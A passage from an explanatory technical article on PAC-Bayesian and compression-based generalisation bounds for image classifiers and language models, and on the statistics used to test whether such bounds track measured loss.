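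| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 62% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 73% |

On ImageNet, the file was 87% smaller than Zhou and colleagues', but the bound improved by only three percentage points because training error rose from 35% to roughly 73%. On CIFAR-10, the 58.2% bound came before the bounds of 74% to 76% that García-Pérez and colleagues obtained without compression in 2025, so the 2025 bounds were not the first non-vacuous ones on that dataset with a prior that used no data.

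Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of random weights lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%. The file size hardly changed, at 1.0 KB, so most of the improvement must have come from lower training error.

### What the compression bounds were meant to explain

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compressibility alone explains many facts about which networks generalise. Their main evidence comes from recomputing the bound after destroying structure in the data or the network.

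With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% for every value of d. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and large ones needed files bigger than the labels. A counting argument shows why fitting random labels cannot give a useful bound. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories take 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or 20.3 KB. A network that reproduces them all is a description of them, so except with tiny probability its file cannot be much shorter. K is then at least about ln 10, and with no training error the relative-entropy form gives at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

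Zhou and colleagues had found a milder version of this effect. They trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels, and all the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Removing half the weights did almost no harm, even with completely random labels. Beyond that point, the networks trained with a larger fraction of random labels lost training accuracy faster.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared architectures. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, about 500,000. When the researchers shuffled the pixels, which removes the local patterns that convolutions use, the fully connected network had the better bound. A network with built-in rotational symmetry had a better bound than an ordinary one on rotated digits, but not on upright ones.

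They also compared SGD with full-batch training, which uses the whole dataset at every step. The best MNIST bounds were 11.6% for SGD and 11.2% for full-batch training, and the researchers concluded that the randomness of SGD is not needed to explain generalisation. The evidence is weaker for the small convolutional network that produced their best CIFAR-10 result. Its bounds were 58.2% for SGD and 61.4% for full-batch training.

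The bound's clearest failure was in tracking the effect of network size. As the researchers widened the convolutional network, its compressed size slowly grew and the bound got worse, whereas larger networks usually do better on new data. They acknowledge this and say their work is only "scratching the surface of explaining generalization".

### Splitting the bound into its two terms

The example of easy agreement in the first section used these bounds. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed network's large training error rose towards its test error as the training set grew, while the KL divergence stayed almost flat. This happened on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 with both d = 3,500 and d = 10,000.

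The method explains both results. A model with a few thousand adjustable numbers can fit a small training set closely but cannot memorise tens of thousands of labels, so with enough data the training error is close to the test error. As for the divergence, d and the number of levels limit the file size. With 3,500 numbers and seven levels, the limit is about 1.2 KB, the size Lotfi and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. That file was already about as large as it could be, so more data could hardly change its size.

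Networks trained on equally large datasets and compressed with the same d have nearly identical complexity terms, so the bound can only rank them by training error. At the CIFAR-10 values in the table, one extra percentage point of training error raises the bound by about one point. Since training error is close to test error for these networks, the bound will follow held-out loss well, but this isn't evidence that compressed size predicts the generalisation gap.

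The bound can also follow a learning curve simply because it tightens with more training data. With the divergence fixed at 6,800 nats and the training error at 32%, it falls from about 80% to 58% as the training set grows from 12,500 to 50,000 images, even if the network gets no better.

The double-descent result of Lotfi and colleagues probably has the same explanation. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets wider. Their bound had a similar shape when they fixed d at 35,000. The maximum file size depends on d and not on width, so most of the change in the bound presumably came from training error.

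### A defence of the compression bounds

Lotfi and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their results suggest a good reply, that the two terms must be judged together. An analyst can always lower training error by allowing a larger file, or shrink the file by tolerating more errors. With random labels, however, it is impossible to get a short file and a low error at once.

The compressed size of the training labels is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to correct its predictions on the training set. For CIFAR-10, the smallest total was 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for the raw labels, so the network has captured a great deal of structure in the labels. A bound that uses a prior trained on half the data could not support this conclusion, because it would not count the bits needed to describe the prior.

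Zhang and Louis also held d fixed in each plot, although it is normally chosen to minimise the bound. The chosen values were 1,000 for MNIST, 2,500 for FashionMNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, so the complexity term did vary with the task. Choosing d separately for each training-set size would probably make the divergence grow too, because more data justifies a longer description.

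This reply answers much of the complaint about the flat KL divergence, but it doesn't justify the stronger claim to have explained why ordinary networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, the bound applies to a network that gets about a third of its training images wrong, while an ordinarily trained network gets nearly all of them right. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether we can infer anything about the original network from a bound on the compressed one.

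### Language models, one document at a time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over tokens and measured in bits. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

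*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for such models. Tokens in the same text depend on one another, so the researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. They bounded a compressed model's expected loss per token on a new document, after mixing its predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. This mixing limits the range of the loss, as in the earlier discussion of cross-entropy. With α = 0.1 the range is still about 19 bits, and the bound multiplies the square-root complexity term by this full range.

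SubLoRA makes the files small enough by combining random subspaces with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. For models with GPT-2's smallest architecture (124 million weights), the table compares the bounds with the losses measured on validation data.

| Training method | Bound (bits) | Validation loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
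| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The bound ranks the three restricted models correctly, and for SubLoRA it is only 1.6 bits above the validation loss. But it ranks the ordinary model last, although that model is by far the best. The ordinary model's loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 20 equally likely tokens, while SubLoRA's loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to guessing among nearly 1,500. The SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text.

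Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better bounds when the training data is held fixed, but the evidence is weak. For models of 124, 354, 458, 773 and 849 million weights, the bounds were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits. The larger models all had lower bounds than the smallest, but by at most 0.17 bits and without a steady trend. Bounds on the error rate were generally better for smaller models. The researchers had tuned the smallest model much more thoroughly, so tuning the larger ones equally well might have widened their advantage in bits.

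### Language models, one token at a time

A training set has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that treats each token as a data point can remain informative for much larger compressed model files. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound using Azuma's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but allows each example to depend on the earlier ones.

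The new bound, however, applies to a different loss. It keeps the contexts from the training text and limits the average loss when the next token after each context is drawn afresh, so it guarantees nothing about new contexts. The researchers argue that this quantity is still meaningful because many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well by memorising the one that appeared in the training text.

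This bound can be applied to models that people use in practice. The researchers computed bounds for versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models that others had already rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Uniform guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits for these models.

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
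| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

(The paper's main table gives 6.39 for the 70-billion model at 2 bits, but the accompanying error rates match those of the chat version in its appendix.)

All these bounds are non-vacuous, but they rank the models in the wrong order. Larger models had lower training loss but worse bounds. At 2 bits per weight, a model with ten times as many weights has a complexity term about 3.2 times as large. If α is 0.1, that term is roughly 1.2 bits for the 7-billion-weight model and 3.6 bits for the 70-billion-weight one, and the drop in training loss is too small to offset the increase.

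The bounds for GPT-2 also get worse as the model gets better. For the versions with 124, 355 and 774 million weights, the bounds were 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits, while accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 46%, 55% and 60%. Even the lowest bound is about 3.3 bits above the validation loss of 4.35 bits in the document-level study, although the two figures average over text differently.

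The researchers also trained three models on antibody sequences and measured validation loss alongside the bound. The largest, with 377 million weights, had the lowest validation loss and the highest bound, 2.41 bits. The smallest, with 94 million, had a bound of 1.62 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless call their bounds predictive of downstream performance, citing correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with another measure of prediction quality. Those correlations cover four sizes of GPT-2 and use an estimate of the quantity being bounded, the loss with redrawn tokens, rather than the bound itself. The bound includes the complexity term and moves in the opposite direction to that estimate.

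The bound does agree with measured quality when model size is constant. It fell steadily from 13.9 to 7.6 bits as the researchers increased GPT-2's context from 0 to 1, 2, 4 and 1,024 previous tokens. Chat versions of LLaMA 2 had worse bounds than the base models, 4.54 against 4.28 bits at 7 billion weights, which the researchers attribute to fine-tuning for dialogue. In both comparisons the files are about the same size, so the differences come almost entirely from training loss, much as in Zhang and Louis's analysis of image classifiers.

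### Bounds that improve with scale

One response to the reversal is to increase the training data along with the model size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the next-token loss of models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data for a given amount of compute. As these models grow, the number of weights per training token stays constant. At 20 tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight, for example, describing the weights takes 0.14 nats per token, whatever the model's size.

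With the square-root form, the complexity term would then be constant too. Finzi and colleagues use an inequality that also accounts for the variance of the loss, so the penalty shrinks when the loss varies less from token to token. They find that this variance and the error from rounding the weights both fall with scale. Their bound on the generalisation gap therefore shrinks as models grow, and larger models have better guarantees as well as lower measured losses. This does not contradict the LLaMA 2 results, because those compare models of different sizes on the same number of tokens.

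*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a way to compress models using training data that models generate themselves. For models of various sizes, each trained on a single pass through 2 billion tokens, it reports bounds that improve with size, as the true test loss does. Bounds from rounding the weights after training were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data, even under idealised assumptions.

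This is the best evidence so far that a compression bound can rank language models of different sizes in the same order as measured loss. It removes the main obstacle in the earlier work, a compressed file that grows in proportion to the number of weights. It is harder to judge from such an experiment whether the complexity term follows the generalisation gap, because a model that sees each token only once has little chance to memorise. Its training loss should be close to its test loss, which leaves hardly any gap to predict.

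*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this work from pretraining to learning from automatically checked answers.

### Bounds for prompts

Users often adapt a language model by changing its prompt instead of its weights. The bound can then be computed for the prompt instead of the network, with another language model supplying the prior, since it assigns a probability to any text. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that probability. Victor Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. With plenty of data, their bounds for image classification were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

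Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used only 150 to 300 examples to bound, with 90% confidence, the error rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when prompted to detect hate speech in online comments. They gave the prior's language model a sentence describing the task, to make sensible prompts more probable under the prior. They then searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound.

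The winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which had a KL divergence of 17 nats (about 25 bits), a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, which the researchers had optimised for accuracy alone, had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its divergence was 83 nats, its bound was vacuous and its test error was 14.1%.

In this pair, the better prompt had the lower bound but not the lower training error. The evidence across all the prompts is weaker, because the prompt with the lowest test error, 10.4%, had a bound of 69.5%, and the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. That prompt's prior was also tuned to prompts from an earlier search on the same task, so its bound holds only if that search used different examples.

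Madras and colleagues computed the bound for the same handwritten prompt, "Does this input contain hate speech?", under two priors. Adjusted to the same number of examples, the bound was 81.8% with an empty description of the task and 64.4% with an informative one. Most of the drop came from the informative prior, which lowered the KL divergence from 40 to 27 nats. The rest came from the measured training error, which was 20% in the first case and 17.5% in the second. The test error was 14.5% in both cases because the prompt was the same.

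## How to test whether a bound moves with measured loss

Researchers use problems with plenty of held-out data to test whether a bound tracks measured loss, partly to learn whether they could trust the bound where such data is scarce. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, gives this scarcity as one reason to predict generalisation from the training data and the weights alone.

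Two large studies introduced most of the statistics in use. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings, including depth, learning rate and batch size. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) varied learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. They trained each of 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the initial weights.

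### A procedure

1. Choose several settings to vary and train a network for every combination of their values. If only the width changes, for example, it may drive both the bound and the loss, even if the two have no other connection.
2. Train each combination with several seeds, using the same stopping rule throughout.
3. Fit the posterior in the same way for every network. Record the noisy training loss, the KL divergence and the full bound separately. Both studies first merged batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, because otherwise the weights can change size without affecting the network's outputs.
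4. Measure the held-out loss of the randomised network, which the bound limits, and of the ordinary network, which people use. The loss function must match the one in the bound.
5. Compare the bound and each of its terms with the held-out loss and with the generalisation gap. Do this across all the networks, then across pairs that differ in one setting.
6. Repeat the comparison with simple baselines, such as the training loss alone or the number of weights.

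### Splitting the covariance

The square-root and linear forms add a complexity term C to the noisy training loss r, so the bound is B = r + C. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across a set of networks. If L is the held-out loss, then

Cov(B, L) = Cov(r, L) + Cov(C, L)

If nearly all of the total comes from Cov(r, L), the training loss alone would have served about as well as the bound. Held-out loss is itself the training loss plus a gap g, so each part divides again:

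Cov(B, L) = Var(r) + Cov(r, g) + Cov(C, r) + Cov(C, g)

Whenever the training loss r varies, Var(r) is positive, which builds in some agreement between the bound and the measured loss. Only Cov(C, g) measures whether the complexity term C moves with the generalisation gap g.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained four nine-layer CIFAR-10 networks from one prior. These networks are a useful test case because the lower a network's bound, the higher its test error. The bounds use the relative-entropy form, which is not a simple sum of training error and a complexity term, so the complexity part in the table is the bound minus the training error.

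| Training objective | Training error | Complexity part | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | 25.1% | 3.9% | 25.4% | 0.3% |
| Quadratic form | 24.3% | 6.0% | 24.5% | 0.2% |
| Linear form | 21.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Reduced KL term | 9.3% | 77.0% | 22.0% | 12.7% |

The bound's covariance with test error is −26.2 squared percentage points, made up of +7.4 from the training error and −33.6 from the complexity part. Yet the complexity part has a correlation of 0.999 with the gap. It rises by nearly six points for each point of gap, which far outweighs the fall in training error. So for these four networks the bound tracks the gap well but moves in the opposite direction to the test error. A study that compared the bound with only one of the two would be misleading.

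### Stopping at a fixed training loss

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its training cross-entropy reached 0.01. If they had trained every network for the same number of passes through the data, some would have fit the training set more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted which generalised better. Even with the 0.01 threshold, the small remaining differences in cross-entropy correlated weakly and positively with the generalisation gap, so the training loss is worth including as a baseline.

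This rule removes most of the variation in the ordinary training loss, but the noisy training loss in the bound can still vary, because some networks are sharper than others. Jiang and colleagues removed that variation too, by looking for the noise level that would raise each network's training error to about 10%. Cov(r, L) is then close to zero, and any agreement with held-out loss must come from the complexity term.

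The result tests the complexity term on its own, but not the bound an analyst would get by choosing the best noise level for each network. The complexity term and that bound may still rank networks in the same order. Suppose the networks make no training errors without noise, the prior and posterior have the same noise level, and sharpness grows with the square of the noise, as in the earlier example. If we also ignore the small logarithmic term, both quantities depend only on the distance from the prior's centre multiplied by the square root of the curvature T, and both increase with that product. The rankings can differ when the noise is so large that sharpness no longer grows with its square.

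Requiring a fixed training loss also limits which networks a study can include. Both studies left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often cannot reach the required loss. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks for 100 passes, then used a loss threshold to choose which ones to compare. They also repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with none, which is a sensible check.

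### Bounds and generalisation measures

Many studies said to test PAC-Bayesian bounds actually test generalisation measures derived from them. For a prior centred on zero, one of the measures used by Dziugaite and colleagues is

√[ (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n ]

The measure's main part, ‖w‖²/(4σ²n), is the same as in the square-root form's complexity term, but the measure leaves out the training loss and has slightly different constants. Another measure, 1/(σ√n), also drops the size of the weights and keeps only the noise level that the network tolerates.

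Doubling every value or taking logarithms leaves the ranking unchanged, but dropping a term that varies between networks may change it. In the earlier example with divergences of 5,000 and 7,000 nats, the first network has the lower complexity term, but the second has the lower full relative-entropy bound.

Even a constant can matter if the training-set size, n, varies, because the formula divides it by n. Jiang and colleagues did not divide their measures by n, which makes no difference when the training-set size is fixed. Dziugaite and colleagues varied the size, so they had to add that division.

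Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether their measures could predict the size of the gap as well as its order. For each measure, they fitted the gap as a constant plus a non-negative multiple of the measure, choosing the constant and multiplier to minimise the largest mean squared error over all combinations of settings. They then compared the result with a prediction that ignored the measure.

### Ranking all the networks at once

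Kendall's tau compares every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher bound also has the higher loss, and disagrees if it has the lower loss:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

In this invented example, two depths are combined with two learning rates:

| Network | Learning rate | Bound | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Low | 0.20 | 5% |
| Shallow | High | 0.22 | 4% |
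| Deep | Low | 0.30 | 8% |
| Deep | High | 0.32 | 7% |

The bound and the measured loss give the same order for all four pairs of a shallow and a deep network, but opposite orders for both pairs of equal depth. The pooled tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, although tau is −1 within each depth. The linear correlation is even higher, at 0.87. Using this bound to choose a learning rate would still give the wrong choice at both depths.

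Jiang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a hypothetical measure that ranks networks correctly by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. Among their networks, its pooled tau would be 0.362. About two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, so a tau of 0.362 means that depth alone correctly orders roughly 77% of those pairs.

Including networks trained on random labels can inflate a correlation further. For Dziugaite and Roy's six MNIST networks trained on true labels, the linear correlation between the bounds and the noisy test errors was about zero. Adding the one network trained on random labels, with its vacuous bound counted as 100%, raises the correlation to 0.998. Tau is less sensitive to one extreme case, but it still rises from −0.07 to 0.24. The increase is little evidence that the bound can rank networks people might choose between, so Jiang and colleagues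 warn against using random labels to create variation.

### Changing one setting at a time

The granulated coefficient of Jiang and colleagues compares only networks that differ in a single setting. For each setting, they group networks so that all other settings are fixed, compute tau within each group and average over the groups. The coefficient, Ψ, is the mean of these averages over all settings. With seven settings of three values each, Ψ uses about 15,000 pairs, fewer than 1% of the 2.4 million pairs in the pooled tau.

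The depth-only measure has a granulated score of 0.11. Even if it perfectly ranked networks that differ in depth, its expected score would be 1/7, or about 0.14, because its ranking is random when any of the other six settings changes.

In the four-network example, the coefficient is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so Ψ is 0. A measure that ranked the networks at random would also have an expected Ψ of 0, so a study should report the coefficient for each setting. Ties also add zero, so a measure that never changes with the learning rate can have the same coefficient as one that ranks networks correctly half the time. Ψ also gives equal weight to every setting, including those that barely affect the loss.

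For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored a "noisy oracle", the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Its pooled tau was 0.71, but its granulated score was 0.49, because changing one setting often moves the gap by less than the noise. A measure with a granulated score near 0.5 therefore does about as well on this test as the true gap with that much noise added.

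### The conditional-independence test

A bound and the gap may move together only because both respond to the same setting. To look for a more direct link, Jiang and colleagues take pairs of networks and record which has the higher measure and which has the larger gap. Given the values of some settings in both networks, they calculate the mutual information between the two answers, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They divide this by the uncertainty about which gap is larger that remains once those settings are known, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest over all choices of up to two settings.

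Mutual information does not show whether a bound rises or falls as the gap grows. In the four-network example, the bound ranks both equal-depth pairs wrongly, yet its score given depth is a perfect 1, because reversing the rankings would make them both right. The final result would still be low, since the score is 0.08 when no settings are known. In the study itself, a measure based on spectral norms scored highest among the norm-based measures even though its rank correlation with the gap was strongly negative. The test therefore needs to be paired with a signed statistic, such as rank correlation.

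Dziugaite and colleagues add that three or more settings could together produce a link that disappears only when all of them are known. The test cannot rule this out by fixing every setting, because that would leave no uncertainty about the gap to explain. The test also averages over the values of the known settings, so successes at other depths can hide a failure at one depth.

### Sign-error and noise

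Dziugaite and colleagues instead count wrong predictions separately for each single change, such as going from three blocks of layers to four with everything else fixed. With ten seeds on each side, there are 100 pairs of networks to compare. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions, so 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5. Nakai and colleagues count ties as half an error. In the four-network example, the sign-error is 0 for both changes of depth and 1 for both changes of learning rate, so the average is 0.5 and the worst case is 1.

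Seeds matter most when two settings give similar results. Suppose the mean test errors for two learning rates differ by 0.3 percentage points, and that seeds add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 points to each network's test error. A measure that depended only on the learning rate, and always ranked the better one first, would misorder about 24% of pairs made up of one network from each learning rate. Comparing averages over ten seeds per learning rate would reduce this to about 1%.

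The limited number of test examples also adds noise. Dziugaite and colleagues give less weight to pairs with similar gaps and discard those whose order is too uncertain according to Hoeffding's inequality. They also drop any change that leaves too few useful pairs. Of 4,000 changes of width, only 328 remained. They find that this filter lowers the average sign-error of many measures but does not seem to affect the worst case.

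With 10,000 test images, the filter discards any pair whose measured gaps differ by less than about two percentage points. In the four-network example, if the training errors are taken as zero, it would remove both changes of learning rate and keep both changes of depth, so the bound would appear to make no mistakes. Keeping a one-point difference would require about 38,000 test images. But Hoeffding's inequality overstates the uncertainty at low error rates. For error rates of 4% and 5%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points even with separate test sets of 10,000 images. Testing both networks on the same images and counting the cases where only one is right would usually be even more precise.

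### Average or worst case

The average sign-error measures much the same thing as the granulated coefficient Ψ, and equals (1 − Ψ)/2 when both use the same weighting. Jiang and colleagues defend averaging because a measure must do well on every setting to score highly. Dziugaite and colleagues object that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. A measure that predicts most changes correctly can have a good average even if it always fails for one change of depth, which the theory then does not explain. They therefore judge a measure by its highest sign-error over a stated family of changes.

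The worst-case score has the opposite weakness, because a measure that fails on one of thousands of changes gets the same score as a measure that fails on all of them. In the researchers' main experiment, every measure had a worst-case sign-error of 1, so the score could not distinguish between them. The score also depends on how finely the researchers divide the changes. When they pooled all changes from one depth to another, regardless of the other settings, some measures had a much lower worst-case sign-error.

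They do not require a measure to track loss under every possible change. For example, a linear classifier's decisions depend on the direction of its weight vector but not on its length. A valid bound for a support vector machine, a standard linear method, may still grow with that length, because the training rule makes length reflect how well the data separates. Stretching the vector after training would raise the bound's value without changing any prediction, but the bound can still be informative about machines trained in the usual way.

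The disagreement is therefore about which changes a theory should cover. A theory meant to explain generalisation should be judged by its worst case over a reasonable family of these changes, provided that the family is fixed before anyone sees the results. Dziugaite and colleagues also show the full distribution of sign-errors for each setting, with its mean and 90th percentile, which is more useful than either summary alone.

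Someone who only wants to pick a good network cares more about how the chosen network performs. Nakai and colleagues test this directly by selecting the network with the lowest value of a measure and checking its generalisation gap. They point out that a network can have a small gap and still do poorly on both training and test data, so a selection test should also record the held-out loss.

### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

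Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that combining sharpness and complexity in one number can lose information. They compare two networks only if one is lower on both, and expect that network to have the smaller generalisation gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which the network that is lower on both has the larger gap.

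The same idea applies to PAC-Bayesian bounds, with the noisy training loss and the KL divergence as the two quantities. The standard formulas all increase with both quantities, so they rank every eligible pair the same way, and the contradiction rate does not depend on which of them the researchers chose.

The rate leaves out pairs of networks whose training error and divergence disagree, but a bound is most useful for those pairs. Among the four CIFAR-10 networks in the covariance example, training error falls at every step as the divergence rises. None of the six pairs is eligible, so the rate is undefined, even though the bound ranks every pair wrongly by test error. A study should therefore report how many pairs were eligible.

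Cheng and colleagues also fit the gap as a weighted sum of sharpness and complexity. They report R², the share of variation in the gap the fit accounts for, and the signs of the two weights. A high R² with a negative weight on complexity contradicts the theory, because the gap then shrinks as complexity grows. A low R² with few contradictions suggests that the order is right but the relationship is not linear.

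### Learning-curve slopes

Held-out loss often falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, n. If it is proportional to n^(−α), a plot of log loss against log n is a straight line with slope −α. For example, if error falls from 8% to 4% when n grows fourfold, α is 0.5. Fitting a second line to the log of the bound and comparing the slopes shows whether the bound and the loss fall at the same rate.

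Much of the bound's slope comes from the division by n. If the divergence is fixed and the noisy network makes no training errors, the exponent is about 0.5 for the square-root form and close to 1 for the relative-entropy form, whatever the dataset. A match on one dataset may therefore be a coincidence, so a better test uses several datasets whose measured losses fall at different rates. It also helps to fit the training loss and complexity term separately, and to plot the points, because a loss that levels off does not follow a single power of n. A bound can match the slope and still be vacuous throughout, because the exponent does not measure the level of the curve.

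### Spread among networks with equal test error

The opposite check is whether a bound changes little when the loss changes little. Zhang and Louis take all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. They compute the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the measure for each pair, then take the median over all pairs. A median of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two within a pair. In the four-network example, two pairs have test errors within one percentage point, and the typical factor is 1.08.

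Some of this spread comes from chance. Zhang and Louis therefore compute the median for pairs that differ only in their seed and subtract it from the median for pairs with different training settings, counting any negative result as zero. Half of the pairs differ by more than the median, and the median doesn't reflect how much more, so a few extreme jumps can go unnoticed.

Rewriting a measure can change its spread without changing how it ranks networks. Taking a square root halves the spread, and adding a large constant to every value almost removes it, so the KL divergence will have a larger spread than the bound computed from it. A measure that ignores training, such as the number of weights, has a spread of zero among networks of one architecture, which is the best possible value, but it cannot rank them.

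## What the correlation studies found

Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 generalisation measures, and PAC-Bayesian measures did better than most. The highest-scoring measure was a measure of sharpness taken from a PAC-Bayesian bound, but the complete bound scored below zero.

### Twelve measures from PAC-Bayesian bounds

The 2,187 networks in their main experiment had two, four or eight blocks of convolutional layers and 192 to 768 channels. Batch size ranged from 32 to 128. Dropout, which switches off a random share of units during training, ranged from 0 to 0.5. The networks also differed in learning rate, weight decay and optimiser. The researchers ran the CIFAR-10 experiment five times and repeated it once on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

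The studies compared each measure with the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) of the ordinary network, without noise in its weights. Nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99%, so the gap was almost the same as the test error.

Every PAC-Bayesian measure starts with a tolerance, which is how far the weights can move before the training error reaches about 10%. The movement is either random noise or the most damaging change the researchers could find, and its scale is either the same for every weight or proportional to the weight's size. The measure is then either the complexity term of a bound, with the prior centred on zero or on the initial weights, or the tolerance alone, inverted so that a network with a low tolerance gets a high value.

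The table also includes five measures based on the size of the weights:

- The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products.
- The balanced layer norm multiplies the squared lengths of the d layers' weights, takes the d-th root and multiplies by d.
- The weight norm and the distance from the initial weights are the squared lengths that appear in the Gaussian KL divergence.
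- The spectral bound is a convolutional version of the margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

For each measure, the table gives the rank correlation with the gap when only one setting changes, the average of those correlations over the seven settings (Ψ), and the pooled Kendall's tau. The last row is the noisy oracle, which is the true gap plus noise of two percentage points.

| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimiser | Weight decay | Width | Ψ | Pooled tau |
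|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, prior at zero | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| Random noise, prior at initial weights | 0.37 | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Random noise, tolerance only | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.346 | 0.303 |
| Worst case, prior at zero | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
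| Worst case, prior at initial weights | 0.54 | −0.52 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.248 | 0.282 |
| Worst case, tolerance only | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Scaled random noise, prior at zero | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.284 | 0.410 |
| Scaled random noise, prior at initial weights | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.04 | 0.87 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.07 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
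| Scaled random noise, tolerance only | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| Scaled worst case, prior at zero | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.32 | −0.91 | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.17 | −0.059 | −0.158 |
| Scaled worst case, prior at initial weights | −0.29 | −0.84 | −0.70 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.63 | −0.17 | −0.541 | −0.225 |
| Scaled worst case, tolerance only | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
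| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| Balanced layer norm | 0.44 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.73 | −0.10 | 0.378 | 0.418 |
| Weight norm | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.32 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.21 | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.341 | −0.263 |
| Spectral bound | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.434 | −0.537 |
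| Noisy oracle | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.487 | 0.714 |

### Which part of the bound follows the gap

The measure closest to the bounds in earlier sections uses random noise and a prior centred on zero. Its Ψ of 0.360 means it correctly orders about 68% of pairs of networks that differ in one setting. Since the noisy training error is about the same for every network, the full square-root bound at that noise level would order them nearly the same way.

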